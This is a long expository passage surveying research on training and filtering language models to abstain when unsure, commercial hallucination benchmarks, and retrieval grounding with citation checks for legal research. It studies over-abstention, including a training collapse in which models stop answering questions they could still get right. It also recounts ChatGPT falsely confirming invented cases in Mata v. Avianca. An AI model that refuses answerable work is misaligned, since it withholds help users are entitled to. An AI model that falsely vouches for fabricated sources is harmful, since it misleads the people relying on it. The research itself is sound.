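Labelled examples can teach a model to abstain. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every question in a training set once. They then added "I am sure" after the correct answer if the model's answer had matched it, and "I am unsure" if it had not, and trained the model on the resulting text. In use, the system asks the model whether it is sure of its answer, and counts "unsure" as an abstention.

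This procedure labels lucky guesses "I am sure", and the labels go out of date as training changes the model. The accuracy figures also cover only the questions the trained model answered, so a model that declined almost every question could score well.

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) used rewards instead. The model responds to questions, and training makes higher-reward responses more likely. A correct answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. This is the scoring rule from the last section with a penalty of 1, so an ideal model would answer whenever it was more than 50% likely to be right.

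The training compares several attempts at the same question. Suppose four of five attempts are wrong and the fifth is "I don't know". The average reward is −0.8, so the abstention did better than average and training makes it more likely. If the other four attempts are right, the average is +0.8 and training makes the abstention less likely. Under a reward for accuracy alone, abstentions and wrong answers both earn −1, so the model learns nothing from the first group of attempts.

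The next table shows how this affected Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on questions that came with retrieved documents. The "Wrong" column gives the hallucination rate, which Wei and colleagues define as wrong answers divided by all questions.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong, as a share of questions answered (risk) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
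| Accuracy reward only | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Abstention earns −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 32% |
| Abstention earns 0 (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |
| Abstention earns +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 24% |

TruthRL gave 20.1 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than a model trained only for accuracy, but also 3.7 fewer right ones. Comparing TruthRL with the untrained model hides this loss, because TruthRL gave more right answers than that model as well as fewer wrong ones. The accuracy-trained model is the fairer comparison because the developer could have used the same training to improve accuracy alone.

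As the reward for abstaining rose, the model lost more right answers for each wrong one it avoided. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed 7.5 wrong answers and 1.1 right ones. Raising it again to +0.5 removed 3.6 wrong answers and 6.1 right ones.

Training on labelled examples did worse than TruthRL. Wei and colleagues made their own version of R-Tuning, which relabelled a training question "I don't know" only if the model failed it in all 256 tries. Given school mathematics problems, which were unlike anything in this training, the trained model abstained on 91%, although it had solved 83% before this training. TruthRL abstained on 3% and solved 85%.

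### Why a hallucination rate proves little

Researchers who study abstention prefer to report coverage (questions answered ÷ all questions) together with risk (wrong answers ÷ questions answered).

Zhang and colleagues give the example of one model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. Out of 10,000 questions, the first model gives 495 right answers and 5 wrong ones, and the second gives 7,200 right answers and 800 wrong ones. Their hallucination rates, as a share of all questions, are 0.05% and 8%. We can't tell from these figures which model is better at abstaining on questions it would get wrong, because the second might also reach 99% if it gave only its 500 most confident answers.

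The TruthRL results show a milder version of this problem. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts in sequence, training cut Llama's hallucination rate from 73% to 16% with documents supplied. But the trained model answered only 31% of the questions, and slightly more than half of those answers were wrong.

A risk-coverage curve avoids the problem by showing every threshold at once. It plots coverage on the horizontal axis and risk on the vertical axis. At the right-hand end, the system answers everything, and its risk is its ordinary error rate. Raising the threshold moves the system to the left. If the confidence score is informative, risk falls as coverage falls, because the remaining answers are more often right. If the score is useless, the curve is flat. With a perfect score, the system would withhold every wrong answer before any right one, so a model that answers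 60% of questions correctly would reach zero risk at 60% coverage.

A filter can operate anywhere along its curve, but a model trained to abstain has only one answer rate, so it is a single point on the graph. To compare the two fairly, one sets the filter's threshold so that both answer the same number of questions, and then compares their risks.

### The two families at the same coverage

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues made this comparison with three open models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. They trained each model separately on each of three sets of short factual questions, which the models had to answer without consulting documents.

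They also separated two reasons why a trained model might make fewer errors. It may have become better at answering, or it may be better at choosing when to abstain. After training, the risk is

risk = (errors before − net corrections − errors withheld) ÷ questions answered

"Errors before" is the number of errors the starting model makes when it answers every question. "Net corrections" is the number of wrong answers that training corrected, minus the number of right answers it made wrong. The next table shows the calculation per 1,000 questions for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

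| System | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, answering everything | 602 | 398 | 0 | 40% |
| Starting model with the agreement filter | 566 | 161 | 273 | 22% |
| TruthRL | 609 | 118 | 273 | 16% |
| Accuracy training with a probe | 599 | 128 | 273 | 18% |

The agreement filter removed 237 wrong answers and 36 right ones, or more than six errors for each right answer lost. TruthRL did better still, but it was no better at choosing when to abstain. It also declined 273 questions, and the starting model had got 235 of them wrong, compared with 237 of those the filter withheld. TruthRL's whole advantage came from about 45 net corrections on the questions it answered. The same pattern held on average across all nine combinations of model and question set. The starting model had been wrong on 84.3% of the questions TruthRL declined and 84.6% of those the filter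 withheld, while better answering lowered TruthRL's risk by about 5 percentage points.

If the gain comes from better answering, a developer could train the model for accuracy in the usual way and add a filter afterwards. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". They compared it with TruthRL, R-Tuning and UCPO, a newer method that recalculates the value of an abstention during training. The table gives the average risk over the nine combinations, measured in each row at the coverage of the method named there.

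| Trained method | Average coverage | Its own risk | Untrained model with agreement filter | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 43% | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 56% | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 41% | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a filter on a model with no new training. TruthRL's results were much closer to those of TAPS. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining. Across all 27 comparisons, TAPS had a mean risk 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL, and it had the lower risk in 17 of them. For a system that answers 560 of every 1,000 questions, the difference in mean risk amounts to about eight fewer wrong answers.

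Even this small lead depends on one model. TAPS was about 5 points ahead of TruthRL on Qwen3-8B, which reasons at length before it answers, but 0.3 points behind on the other two models. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the two approaches are about equal than that TAPS is superior. Equality is still useful to a claimant. Companies already train their models for accuracy, so the alternative design could be the same product with a filter added, which is easier to argue for than a model trained differently.

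With either approach, the system declined almost half of the questions, and about a quarter of the answers it gave were still marked wrong. The true error rate is probably somewhat lower, because the model that marked the answers was stricter than human markers. They disagreed on 27 of 300 checked outputs, and in 25 of those the model had given no credit for a right answer.

### Why the answer rate of a trained model is hard to set

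A company might want its chatbot to abstain more readily on legal questions than on film trivia. With a filter, it can set a different threshold for each. With abstention training, the obvious setting to adjust is the reward for abstaining. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −1 and an abstention scores a, answering has the higher expected score when p, the chance of being right, is above (1 + a)/2. Abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 therefore correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%.

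Changing the reward for abstaining had little effect on how often the models that Zhang and colleagues trained answered questions. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B answered 73.9% of questions with the lowest of the three rewards and 72.7% with the highest. In eight of the nine combinations, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points. In the ninth, Llama answered more questions as the reward rose, the opposite of the intended effect.

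They also tried more extreme rewards for abstaining. At −1, where abstaining is penalized as much as an error, the models answered nearly everything. At −0.9, coverage fell abruptly, even though an ideal model would abstain only when it was less than 5% likely to be right. Raising the reward further made little difference.

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, offer a mathematical explanation for a severe form of this collapse, in which the model stops answering almost entirely. Let p now be the model's probability of answering at all. In simplified form, each training step changes the model's tendency to answer in proportion to

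p(1 − p) × (average score from answering − β × drift)

Drift is the change in the model's tendency to answer from its starting value, and is negative if the model now answers less. Developers include the β term to keep the model from moving too far from the original.

If the training questions are hard enough that answering all of them loses points on average, training pushes p down. The adjustments that make the model abstain more on hard questions also affect easy ones, because the same parameters handle both. The reward and the anchor are both multiplied by p(1 − p), which approaches zero as p does. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.001 at p = 0.001, so everything that could bring the model back to answering is about 250 times weaker. The average reward still rises towards zero, because a model that always abstains loses no points, and a developer tracking it would think that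 training was going well.

Che and colleagues produced this collapse in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Within ten training steps, the median probability that it would answer a question fell from 100% to below 1% on a set of 500 questions it could answer reliably. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had stopped answering questions it could still get right. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the model kept answering the easy ones. A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, also stopped answering within ten steps. It recovered after more than 6,000 steps, but that result comes from a single training run.

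They found another fault in training that compares several attempts at a question. Once the model rarely answers, each group of attempts contains at most one answer, and the usual rescaling of rewards discards their size. A penalty of 9 then has the same effect as a penalty of 1, so a developer who wanted the model to answer only when 90% sure would be training it towards a 50% threshold.

This theory only partly explains the results of Zhang and colleagues. Their models never stopped answering altogether, but settled at answer rates between about 19% and 92%, depending on the model and the questions, and stayed near them. TruthRL also avoided severe collapse in its original experiments. Che and colleagues suggest that this is because its penalty was 1 and its training questions may have been easy enough for answering to earn more reward than abstaining. The table above supports this explanation,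 since the untrained Llama got 48.8% right and 43.5% wrong. In that experiment, abstention also rose steadily from 15% to 34% as the reward increased, which is an exception to the narrow range of answer rates.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found both patterns on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. Granite, a model with 2 billion parameters, abstained on 7% of questions when the reward for abstaining was −0.25, 78% when it was 0, and 100% when it was 0.3. The larger Qwen-3-4B abstained on 6.5%, 16% and 41% at the same rewards. At the highest reward, Qwen's wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3% of questions and its right answers from 67.5% to 48.0%, so it lost almost one right answer for every error it avoided. The test had only about 100 questions, so these percentages are rough, but the difference between the two models is too large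 to be chance. A company would have to train and test its own model to find out which way it behaves.

Che and colleagues recommend keeping the decision to abstain out of training. The model answers every question and gives a confidence estimate, and the operator applies a threshold afterwards. They reward the estimate with the Brier score, which subtracts the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). With the Brier score alone, a model could do well by answering hard questions badly and reporting low confidence, so they add a larger reward for being right. In the small model, this raised accuracy from 43% to 69% and coverage from 47% to about 80%. The method is selective answering with a better confidence score, which is much the same design as TAPS.

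### What a statistical guarantee covers

The operator of a filter still has to choose the threshold. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, choose it in a way that guarantees a limit on errors. Their method, which comes from a branch of statistics called conformal prediction, needs a set of calibration questions with known answers. The operator runs the system on these and picks the lowest threshold at which

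(wrong answers given + 1) ÷ (calibration questions + 1) ≤ target

With 99 calibration questions and a target of 10%, the system may give at most nine wrong answers. With eight, even zero wrong answers gives 1/9, which is above 10%, so the system has to abstain on every question.

The guarantee is that the system will answer a new question wrongly at most 10% of the time, on average over calibration sets and new questions. It holds only if the new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions, meaning roughly that shuffling them all together would not change the statistics. A system calibrated on trivia therefore has no such guarantee when users ask for court decisions.

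The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, so a system that always abstains satisfies it. One test with Google's Gemini Pro used 800 calibration questions from TriviaQA, a target of 10% and a score based on agreement. Wrong answers came to 7.1% of all questions, which met the target. But the system abstained on 65.3% of questions, so about one in five of the answers it gave was wrong. With a looser target of 20%, it abstained on only 11.5%, and about one in six of its answers was wrong. The stricter target removed most of the answers without making the rest more reliable. The test set had only 200 questions, so the slightly higher error rate among the remaining answers could be due to chance.

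The average error rate can also meet a target when the system always fails on one kind of question. Suppose 50 of 1,000 legal questions ask for a decision that does not exist, and the system invents a case for all 50 and makes 30 errors on the other 950. Its overall error rate is 8%, which meets a 10% target, yet everyone who asked for a nonexistent decision received a fabrication. The guarantee does not establish whether any single answer is right or how errors are distributed among different kinds of users.

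Some versions of the method offer a guarantee that holds with, for example, 95% probability. This is the probability of drawing a calibration set for which the guarantee holds, not the probability that a given answer is right.

### Mistakes that filters miss

Like the two-answer filter, any score based on agreement misses an error that the model repeats every time. In the Gemini Pro test, one version of the score counted how many of ten further answers matched the first. With 300 or more calibration questions, the method abstained on every question, apparently because even unanimous agreement let through too many wrong answers to meet the 10% target.

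Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, tried to address this weakness by combining a filter with a plain instruction to abstain when the evidence is insufficient. The filter averages three measures: agreement among three samples, stability when someone rewords the question, and the share of the answer's words that appear in the supplied text. It withholds the answer if the average is below 0.45. The test used 50 questions and three older OpenAI models. Ten questions had answers in the supplied text. The other forty called for abstention, for example because the text was off the subject or two sources contradicted each other.

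On the contradictory sources, the filter alone let through wrong answers to seven of the ten questions with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The models picked one source and repeated it consistently, in words that appeared in the text, so none of the three measures indicated a problem. The instruction prevented all of these errors, but it also made both models abstain on one of the ten answerable questions (10%). The combined system gave wrong answers to 0% to 4% of all 50 questions and kept the needless abstention.

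These figures make the design look better than it is, because 40 of the 50 questions called for abstention. A system that refused everything would have scored 80% with no hallucinations, and the filter alone scored between 76% and 82%. Adding the filter to the instruction changed none of the totals for the two newer models, but it helped GPT-3.5, which often did not follow the instruction. On 100 further questions with no text supplied, GPT-3.5 abstained on 62 with the instruction alone and on all 100 with the filter added.

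A model's internal activations may reveal uncertainty that its answers do not. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied unanswerable questions, such as those about a passage that lacks the relevant fact. They compared how strongly ten open models leaned towards answering and towards abstaining just before the first word, and found that the models leaned towards answering 27% of these questions. A small classifier that read a few of the models' internal components made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often and cut needless abstentions by a factor of 2.5.

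This is closer to the lawyer's situation than trivia is, because a request for a nonexistent case has no correct answer either. But the researchers trained the classifier on examples of both answerable and unanswerable questions, and a company would need to build a similar collection of requests for real and nonexistent cases.

### Longer answers

The shortness of the answers is probably a bigger obstacle to applying these results to commercial chatbots than the small size of the models. Zhang and colleagues told their models to reply with a single name, date or similar item, and list retrieval and multi-step tasks among what remains to be tested. Che and colleagues forced their models to choose between answering and refusing with the first word, and have not tested refusals in ordinary prose. As for size, Nguyen and colleagues repeated their gains on models with 27 to 35 billion parameters,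 and the two-answer filter removed about two thirds of the errors from three leading commercial models.

The limited evidence on longer replies is mixed. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues tested Gemini Pro on trivia and on puzzles about when a person could have visited a place, and it sometimes answered the puzzles with a paragraph of reasoning. To keep wrong answers below 5% of all questions, a filter based on agreement abstained on 33% of the puzzles, while one based on log-probability abstained on 61%. The agreement filter therefore worked better with longer wording, but each paragraph still led to a single answer that was right or wrong.

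Jha and colleagues had less success with open-ended mathematics. Before training, Granite answered "I don't know" to 0.03% of the problems. Rewards can only strengthen a response that the model sometimes gives, so the reward training produced no abstentions. When they first taught the model to abstain by relabelling a random 30% of its training answers, wrong answers fell from 50% to 26% and right answers from 50% to 35%.

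A legal memo is harder still because it makes many claims. If each of ten citations has a 95% chance of being real, and the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are real is only about 60%. Withholding a memo with one fake citation would also discard the nine real ones, so the filter would have to score each citation separately. Agreement is also a less reliable guide here, because two sound memos on the same point may cite different cases. A program could instead look up each citation in a database of decisions, which is a form of retrieval.

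## Do commercial models now abstain when they do not know?

A claimant's strongest evidence would be a competing product that was on sale at the time, answered about as many questions correctly and abstained more often. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is one example when compared with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a large test of factual knowledge in spring 2026, the two gave almost the same number of right answers, but GPT-5.5 abstained less often and gave about two thirds more wrong answers.

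### How AA-Omniscience scores an answer

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The test has 6,000 difficult questions, each with one short answer, on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. One question is which Privy Council case of 2020 addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. A model that guesses may name the wrong case or make one up.

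The models get no documents and no web search. Their instructions tell them that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Another model then marks each reply as correct, partly correct (accurate but at the wrong level of detail), incorrect or not attempted. Artificial Analysis reports three figures:

- Accuracy = correct ÷ all questions
- Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions
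- Hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)

The net score is accuracy with a penalty of 1 for each error. The hallucination rate covers only the questions the model did not answer correctly, so a rate of 86% doesn't mean 86% of its answers are wrong.

This rate can rise even when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions in 100 right and 10 wrong, and declines the other 40. Its rate is 10 out of the 50 it didn't get right, or 20%. If it then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it declined, it still gets 10 wrong, but its rate rises to 10 out of 20, or 50%. A model that knows very little can also have a low rate. In September 2026, the lowest rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was 1%, achieved by MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

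The net score also has a weakness, because a model that refused every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original test. Looking at right and wrong answers separately is safer. The share of all questions answered wrongly is the accuracy minus the net score.

### GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports that when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it had the highest accuracy yet on the test, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The table compares it with three rivals. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published ones, and both they and the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.7 could be off by about a point.

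| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56% | 39% | 5% | 88% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55% | 22% | 23% | 50% | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% | 20% | 34% | 36% | 26 |

The rate for Gemini 3 Pro comes from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the model's net score comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard of March 2026. Artificial Analysis listed the other net scores in April.

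GPT-5.5 attempted nearly every question, despite the instruction to admit ignorance. Per 100 questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 2 fewer right answers than GPT-5.5 and 15 fewer wrong ones. Gemini is therefore the better choice on these questions if a wrong answer does more than about a seventh as much harm as a right answer does good. Claude made slightly fewer errors than Gemini but also gave 9 fewer right answers per 100 questions, so its record is weaker evidence that a company can make a model abstain without losing many right answers.

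Wrong answers fell from about 39% of questions with Gemini 3 Pro to 22% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, while accuracy barely changed. Google released the older model in November 2025, and the newer one was on the leaderboard by March 2026, so the change took a few months at most.

In the original test, competing models with the same accuracy already differed in how often they gave wrong answers. Jackson and colleagues found that GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 both had an accuracy of 39%, but their hallucination rates were 81% and 64% respectively. That works out at about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions for GPT-5 and 39 for Grok 4. Grok 4 was still not cautious, since it gave as many wrong answers as right ones.

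### Abstention in later versions

OpenAI narrowed the gap within months. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. The next table compares these two with other models that Artificial Analysis tested on the same questions by the end of September 2026. The figures for wrong answers are again calculated.

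| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 38% | 3% | 92% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 8% | 42% | 15% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |

GPT-6 Astra made half as many errors as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and gave more correct answers. Someone misled by Sol could cite this result, but a successor released after the sale is weaker evidence than a competing model that was already on the market at the time.

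Google went much further with Gemini 4 Argon, but it gave fewer right answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its accuracy was 5 points below that of Gemini 3.1 Pro and 13 below that of GPT-6 Astra. With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, Argon and Astra had almost equal net scores, 42 and 43. With a penalty of 3, the scores would be about 26 for Argon and 6 for Astra. With no penalty, Astra would lead by 13 points. Neither is the safer design for every purpose. Argon was available only to selected users at the time.

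Anthropic's newer models, by contrast, abstain less. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and, per 100 questions, gave about 2 more right answers and about 2 more wrong ones than Fable 5, which left its net score unchanged. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* likewise attributes Opus 5's higher hallucination rate, 50%, to a greater tendency to answer when unsure. So abstention does not automatically improve as models become more capable. Where it declines, a claimant can cite the company's own earlier model as evidence that the company knew how to build one that abstained more.

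### The leading models in December 2026

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced part of the question set, removing questions that had become too easy or were already public, correcting ambiguous ones and adding new ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Scores from before and after the change are not comparable, so GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 59% is not evidence that it guesses more than GPT-6 Astra did.

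On the new questions, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. It therefore gets about 12% of all questions wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% or so of questions it does not answer fully correctly, is a little over half. GPT-6.2 Astra is second in accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives hallucination rates of 59% for Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, so all three models still guess more often than not when they do not know the answer.

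Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have a rate of 4%, the lowest of any model. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) accordingly calls Carbon the least likely to hallucinate. A model with this rate answers at most about 4 questions in 100 incorrectly, whatever its accuracy, compared with 12 for Fable 5.2.

Gemini 4 also gives fewer correct answers than Fable 5.2, which has the three highest net scores, from 67 down to 64, at different settings. A model with a 4% hallucination rate would have scored above 64 if it had answered more than about 66% of the questions correctly, so both Gemini models must have answered about 66% or fewer correctly. That is at least 13 points below Fable 5.2's best accuracy. Gemini 4 shows that a leading company can sell a model that rarely guesses, but it doesn't show more abstention at equal accuracy. The comparison between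 Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 remains the better example of that.

Developers now have some reason to care about the difference, because Artificial Analysis bases 10% of its overall ranking on accuracy in this test and 5% on avoiding hallucination. Kalai and colleagues had asked for well-known rankings to penalize guessing in roughly this way, although accuracy still counts for twice as much here.

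### Questions that have no answer

Every question in AA-Omniscience has a correct answer, unlike the lawyer's request, so a model could do well on the test and still invent the case.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested this kind of request directly. They gave 20 leading models questions from 20 datasets, covering several reasons why a definite answer would be wrong:

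- Nobody knows the answer.
- The question leaves out something essential, as when a user asks for a filing deadline without naming the court.
- The question contains a mistaken assumption. A request to explain why a court overruled a precedent is a false-premise question if the court never did so.
- The answer is a matter of opinion.
- The model's information is out of date.

The lawyer's request most resembles a false-premise question, because it presupposes that a helpful decision exists. Kirichenko and colleagues concluded that abstention was an unsolved problem and that making models larger did little to help. Jackson and colleagues later found much the same on answerable questions, where larger open models contained more knowledge but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

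More surprisingly, training reasoning models to work through a problem at length before answering made them worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects this training concentrates on. One plausible explanation is that nearly all the training problems have solutions, so a model earns more reward by continuing until it produces one than by stopping to say that the problem can't be answered.

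*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models had some internal recognition that a problem was unsolvable, but often failed to say so in their answers. It also proposed a method that made the models abstain more often. These results agree with what Nguyen and colleagues found with their classifier, and suggest that a developer may be able to improve abstention without teaching the model anything new about the world.

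The newer commercial results partly contradict the pessimistic reading of AbstentionBench. Gemini 4 Argon reached its low hallucination rates at its highest reasoning setting, so a model can reason extensively and still abstain often. GPT-6 Astra also reasons before answering, and it abstained far more than GPT-5.6 Sol. But these models were abstaining on hard questions that had answers, so their scores do not establish that they would notice a false premise.

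### What a rival's record can prove

Comparing GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro cannot show how many errors GPT-5.5 would have avoided if OpenAI had changed only its willingness to say "I don't know". Besides abstaining at different rates, the two models come from different companies, which used different training data and methods. GPT-5.5 was also stronger overall, scoring 3 points higher on Artificial Analysis' general index.

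This problem remains even when two models are equally accurate, because a model that guesses instead of abstaining gets a few extra answers right by luck. An abstaining model with the same accuracy can therefore probably answer slightly more questions without guessing. We also can't infer from Gemini's record how well GPT-5.5 could have identified and withheld its own wrong answers.

The same caution applies to comparing two versions from one company. GPT-6 Astra improved in both accuracy and abstention, which Artificial Analysis presents as an improvement with no loss of accuracy. As with TruthRL, the proper comparison would be with the same model trained for accuracy alone, which might have scored higher than 63%.

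How much this objection matters depends on what the claimant uses the rival to prove. If the proposed alternative is the whole competing product, the claimant can show that a general model with fewer errors was feasible without isolating the effect of abstention. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a much closer substitute for GPT-5.5 than a database with a calculator, but its other differences, including weaker performance on some tasks, then count in the comparison. If the alternative is GPT-5.5 with more abstention, the rival shows only that the goal was realistic, and the claimant needs a controlled experiment to show what the change would do. Tests that vary one thing in a single model, like the consistency filter or the instruction that made GPT-5-mini guess as often as o4-mini, are better suited to that.

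The test could favor one company's models. GPT-5 wrote the questions, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording might suit models from the same family. If so, GPT-5.5 made its errors despite an advantage. A Google model marked the answers, but they chose it because its marks matched those of human markers more closely than the alternatives' did. A gap of 15 wrong answers in 100 is too large to attribute to biased marking without evidence.

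A more important limitation is that the test tells every model to prefer abstention over error. Few people add that to an ordinary request, and a product that follows the instruction well might guess more without it. A company could include the same sentence in the hidden instructions that accompany each user's request, so abstention would still be feasible, but a claimant would have to show how the rival product behaved when customers used it.

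Dates also limit these comparisons, since the models in the tables all came out in late 2025 or 2026. Jackson and colleagues do place Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, among the models with less knowledge but relatively low hallucination rates. Someone harmed by a chatbot in 2023 could not cite a comparable product from this test.

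## How does retrieval grounding work, and where does it fail?

If a model answers from memory, the best reply it can give to the lawyer's request is that it knows of no such decision. With retrieval grounding, the system searches a collection of court decisions before it answers. An operator can add new decisions to the collection without retraining the model. According to Johnston's *Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG)*, researchers at Facebook described the method in 2020, so it was public two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

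### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose the lawyer puts the request about the airline passenger to a retrieval-based research tool. The operator has already split every document in the collection into passages and converted each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. The tool converts the question in the same way and looks for passages whose vectors point in nearly the same direction. Tian Bo Zhang, in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, an introduction for lawyers, gives the usual formula:

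similarity = (A · B) ÷ (|A| × |B|)

To get A · B, the program multiplies each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other, then adds the results. Dividing by the vectors' lengths, |A| and |B|, lets a short question match a long passage. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way and score 1, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and score 0.

A vague question gives a poor match. The lawyer named no country or court, so the search may return decisions from the wrong country or court. The tool then ranks the passages and keeps the best few, sometimes only those above a minimum score such as 0.8. The score measures similarity of subject, not whether a passage is current or binding. An overruled decision about late claims can therefore score about as high as the decision that overruled it, because the two use much the same words.

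A passage can also be on the right subject without containing the answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining 404 errors would score well, but it doesn't name a laboratory. If no passage reaches the minimum score, the tool can report that it found nothing, or it can let the model answer from memory, which leaves the lawyer no better off than with an ordinary chatbot.

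Next, the tool copies the chosen passages into the model's prompt, with an instruction to answer only from them and to say so if they don't contain the answer. The model's training still influences what it writes, so Zhang goes too far in saying that this instruction forces every sentence to rest on a specific piece of evidence or to be an "I don't know".

Retrieval may not help even when it finds the right passage. Models tend to overlook material in the middle of a long prompt. Splitting documents also removes context, for example when a passage on page 50 depends on reasoning from page 5. In the lawyer's case, a sentence stating that late claims may proceed could be the court's summary of an argument it went on to reject.

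Finally, the model adds citations to its statements. If it cites a real decision for a statement the decision doesn't support, the answer is misgrounded. The false premise in the lawyer's request makes this error more likely. A model with five real decisions about deadlines in its prompt may answer as if the premise were true and present the closest decision as favorable. The lawyer could look up the citation, find that the case exists, and still lose the argument because the case doesn't support it.

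### Retrieval, existence checks and support checks

Retrieval controls what the model reads, but someone has to check its output separately. A closed collection of verified case law keeps invented cases out of the prompt, but the model can still misread the real ones. Zhang overlooks this risk when writing that CoCounsel, a research tool from Thomson Reuters, avoids the possibility of hallucinations by drawing on such a collection.

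An existence check looks up each citation in a database of real court decisions. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes one built by the Free Law Project, a nonprofit that publishes court records. The tool flags any citation it can't find among the more than 18 million in the project's database. The project launched the developer version in 2024.

This kind of lookup can nearly eliminate invented citations because it requires no understanding of the law. The product only has to check whether each citation is in the database, and it can withhold any that isn't. If the database lacks a real decision, the user loses a good citation. An invented case name may also come with the volume and page number of a real case, so the program has to compare names too.

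Asking the model whether its citations are real does not establish that they exist. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for citing decisions that ChatGPT had made up. As Zhang recounts, the lawyers had asked ChatGPT to verify the cases, and it falsely confirmed that they were in the standard legal databases.

A support check compares a statement with the source it cites. The table shows why a carefully designed product needs both checks, and why even both are not enough.

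| Error | Existence check | Support check |
|---|---|---|
| The cited case does not exist | Catches it | Catches it, because there is nothing to read |
| The case exists but does not support the point | Misses it | Can catch it |
| The case supports the point, but a higher court has overruled it | Misses it | Misses it |
| The source supports the point, but the source is wrong | Misses it | Misses it |

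Hicks recommends checking for overruled cases with a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision. To catch real cases that don't support the point they are cited for, Hicks recommends reading them carefully.

Programs can do some of this reading, but much less reliably than they can look up a citation. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues at Google used two models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge whether long answers kept to a supplied document. They compared the models' judgments with human ratings of 320 answers. The published scores imply that the human raters found an unsupported claim in 68 of the answers. GPT-5 caught 46 of those 68 but also rejected 69 of the other 252. Gemini caught 33 and rejected 42 of the others.

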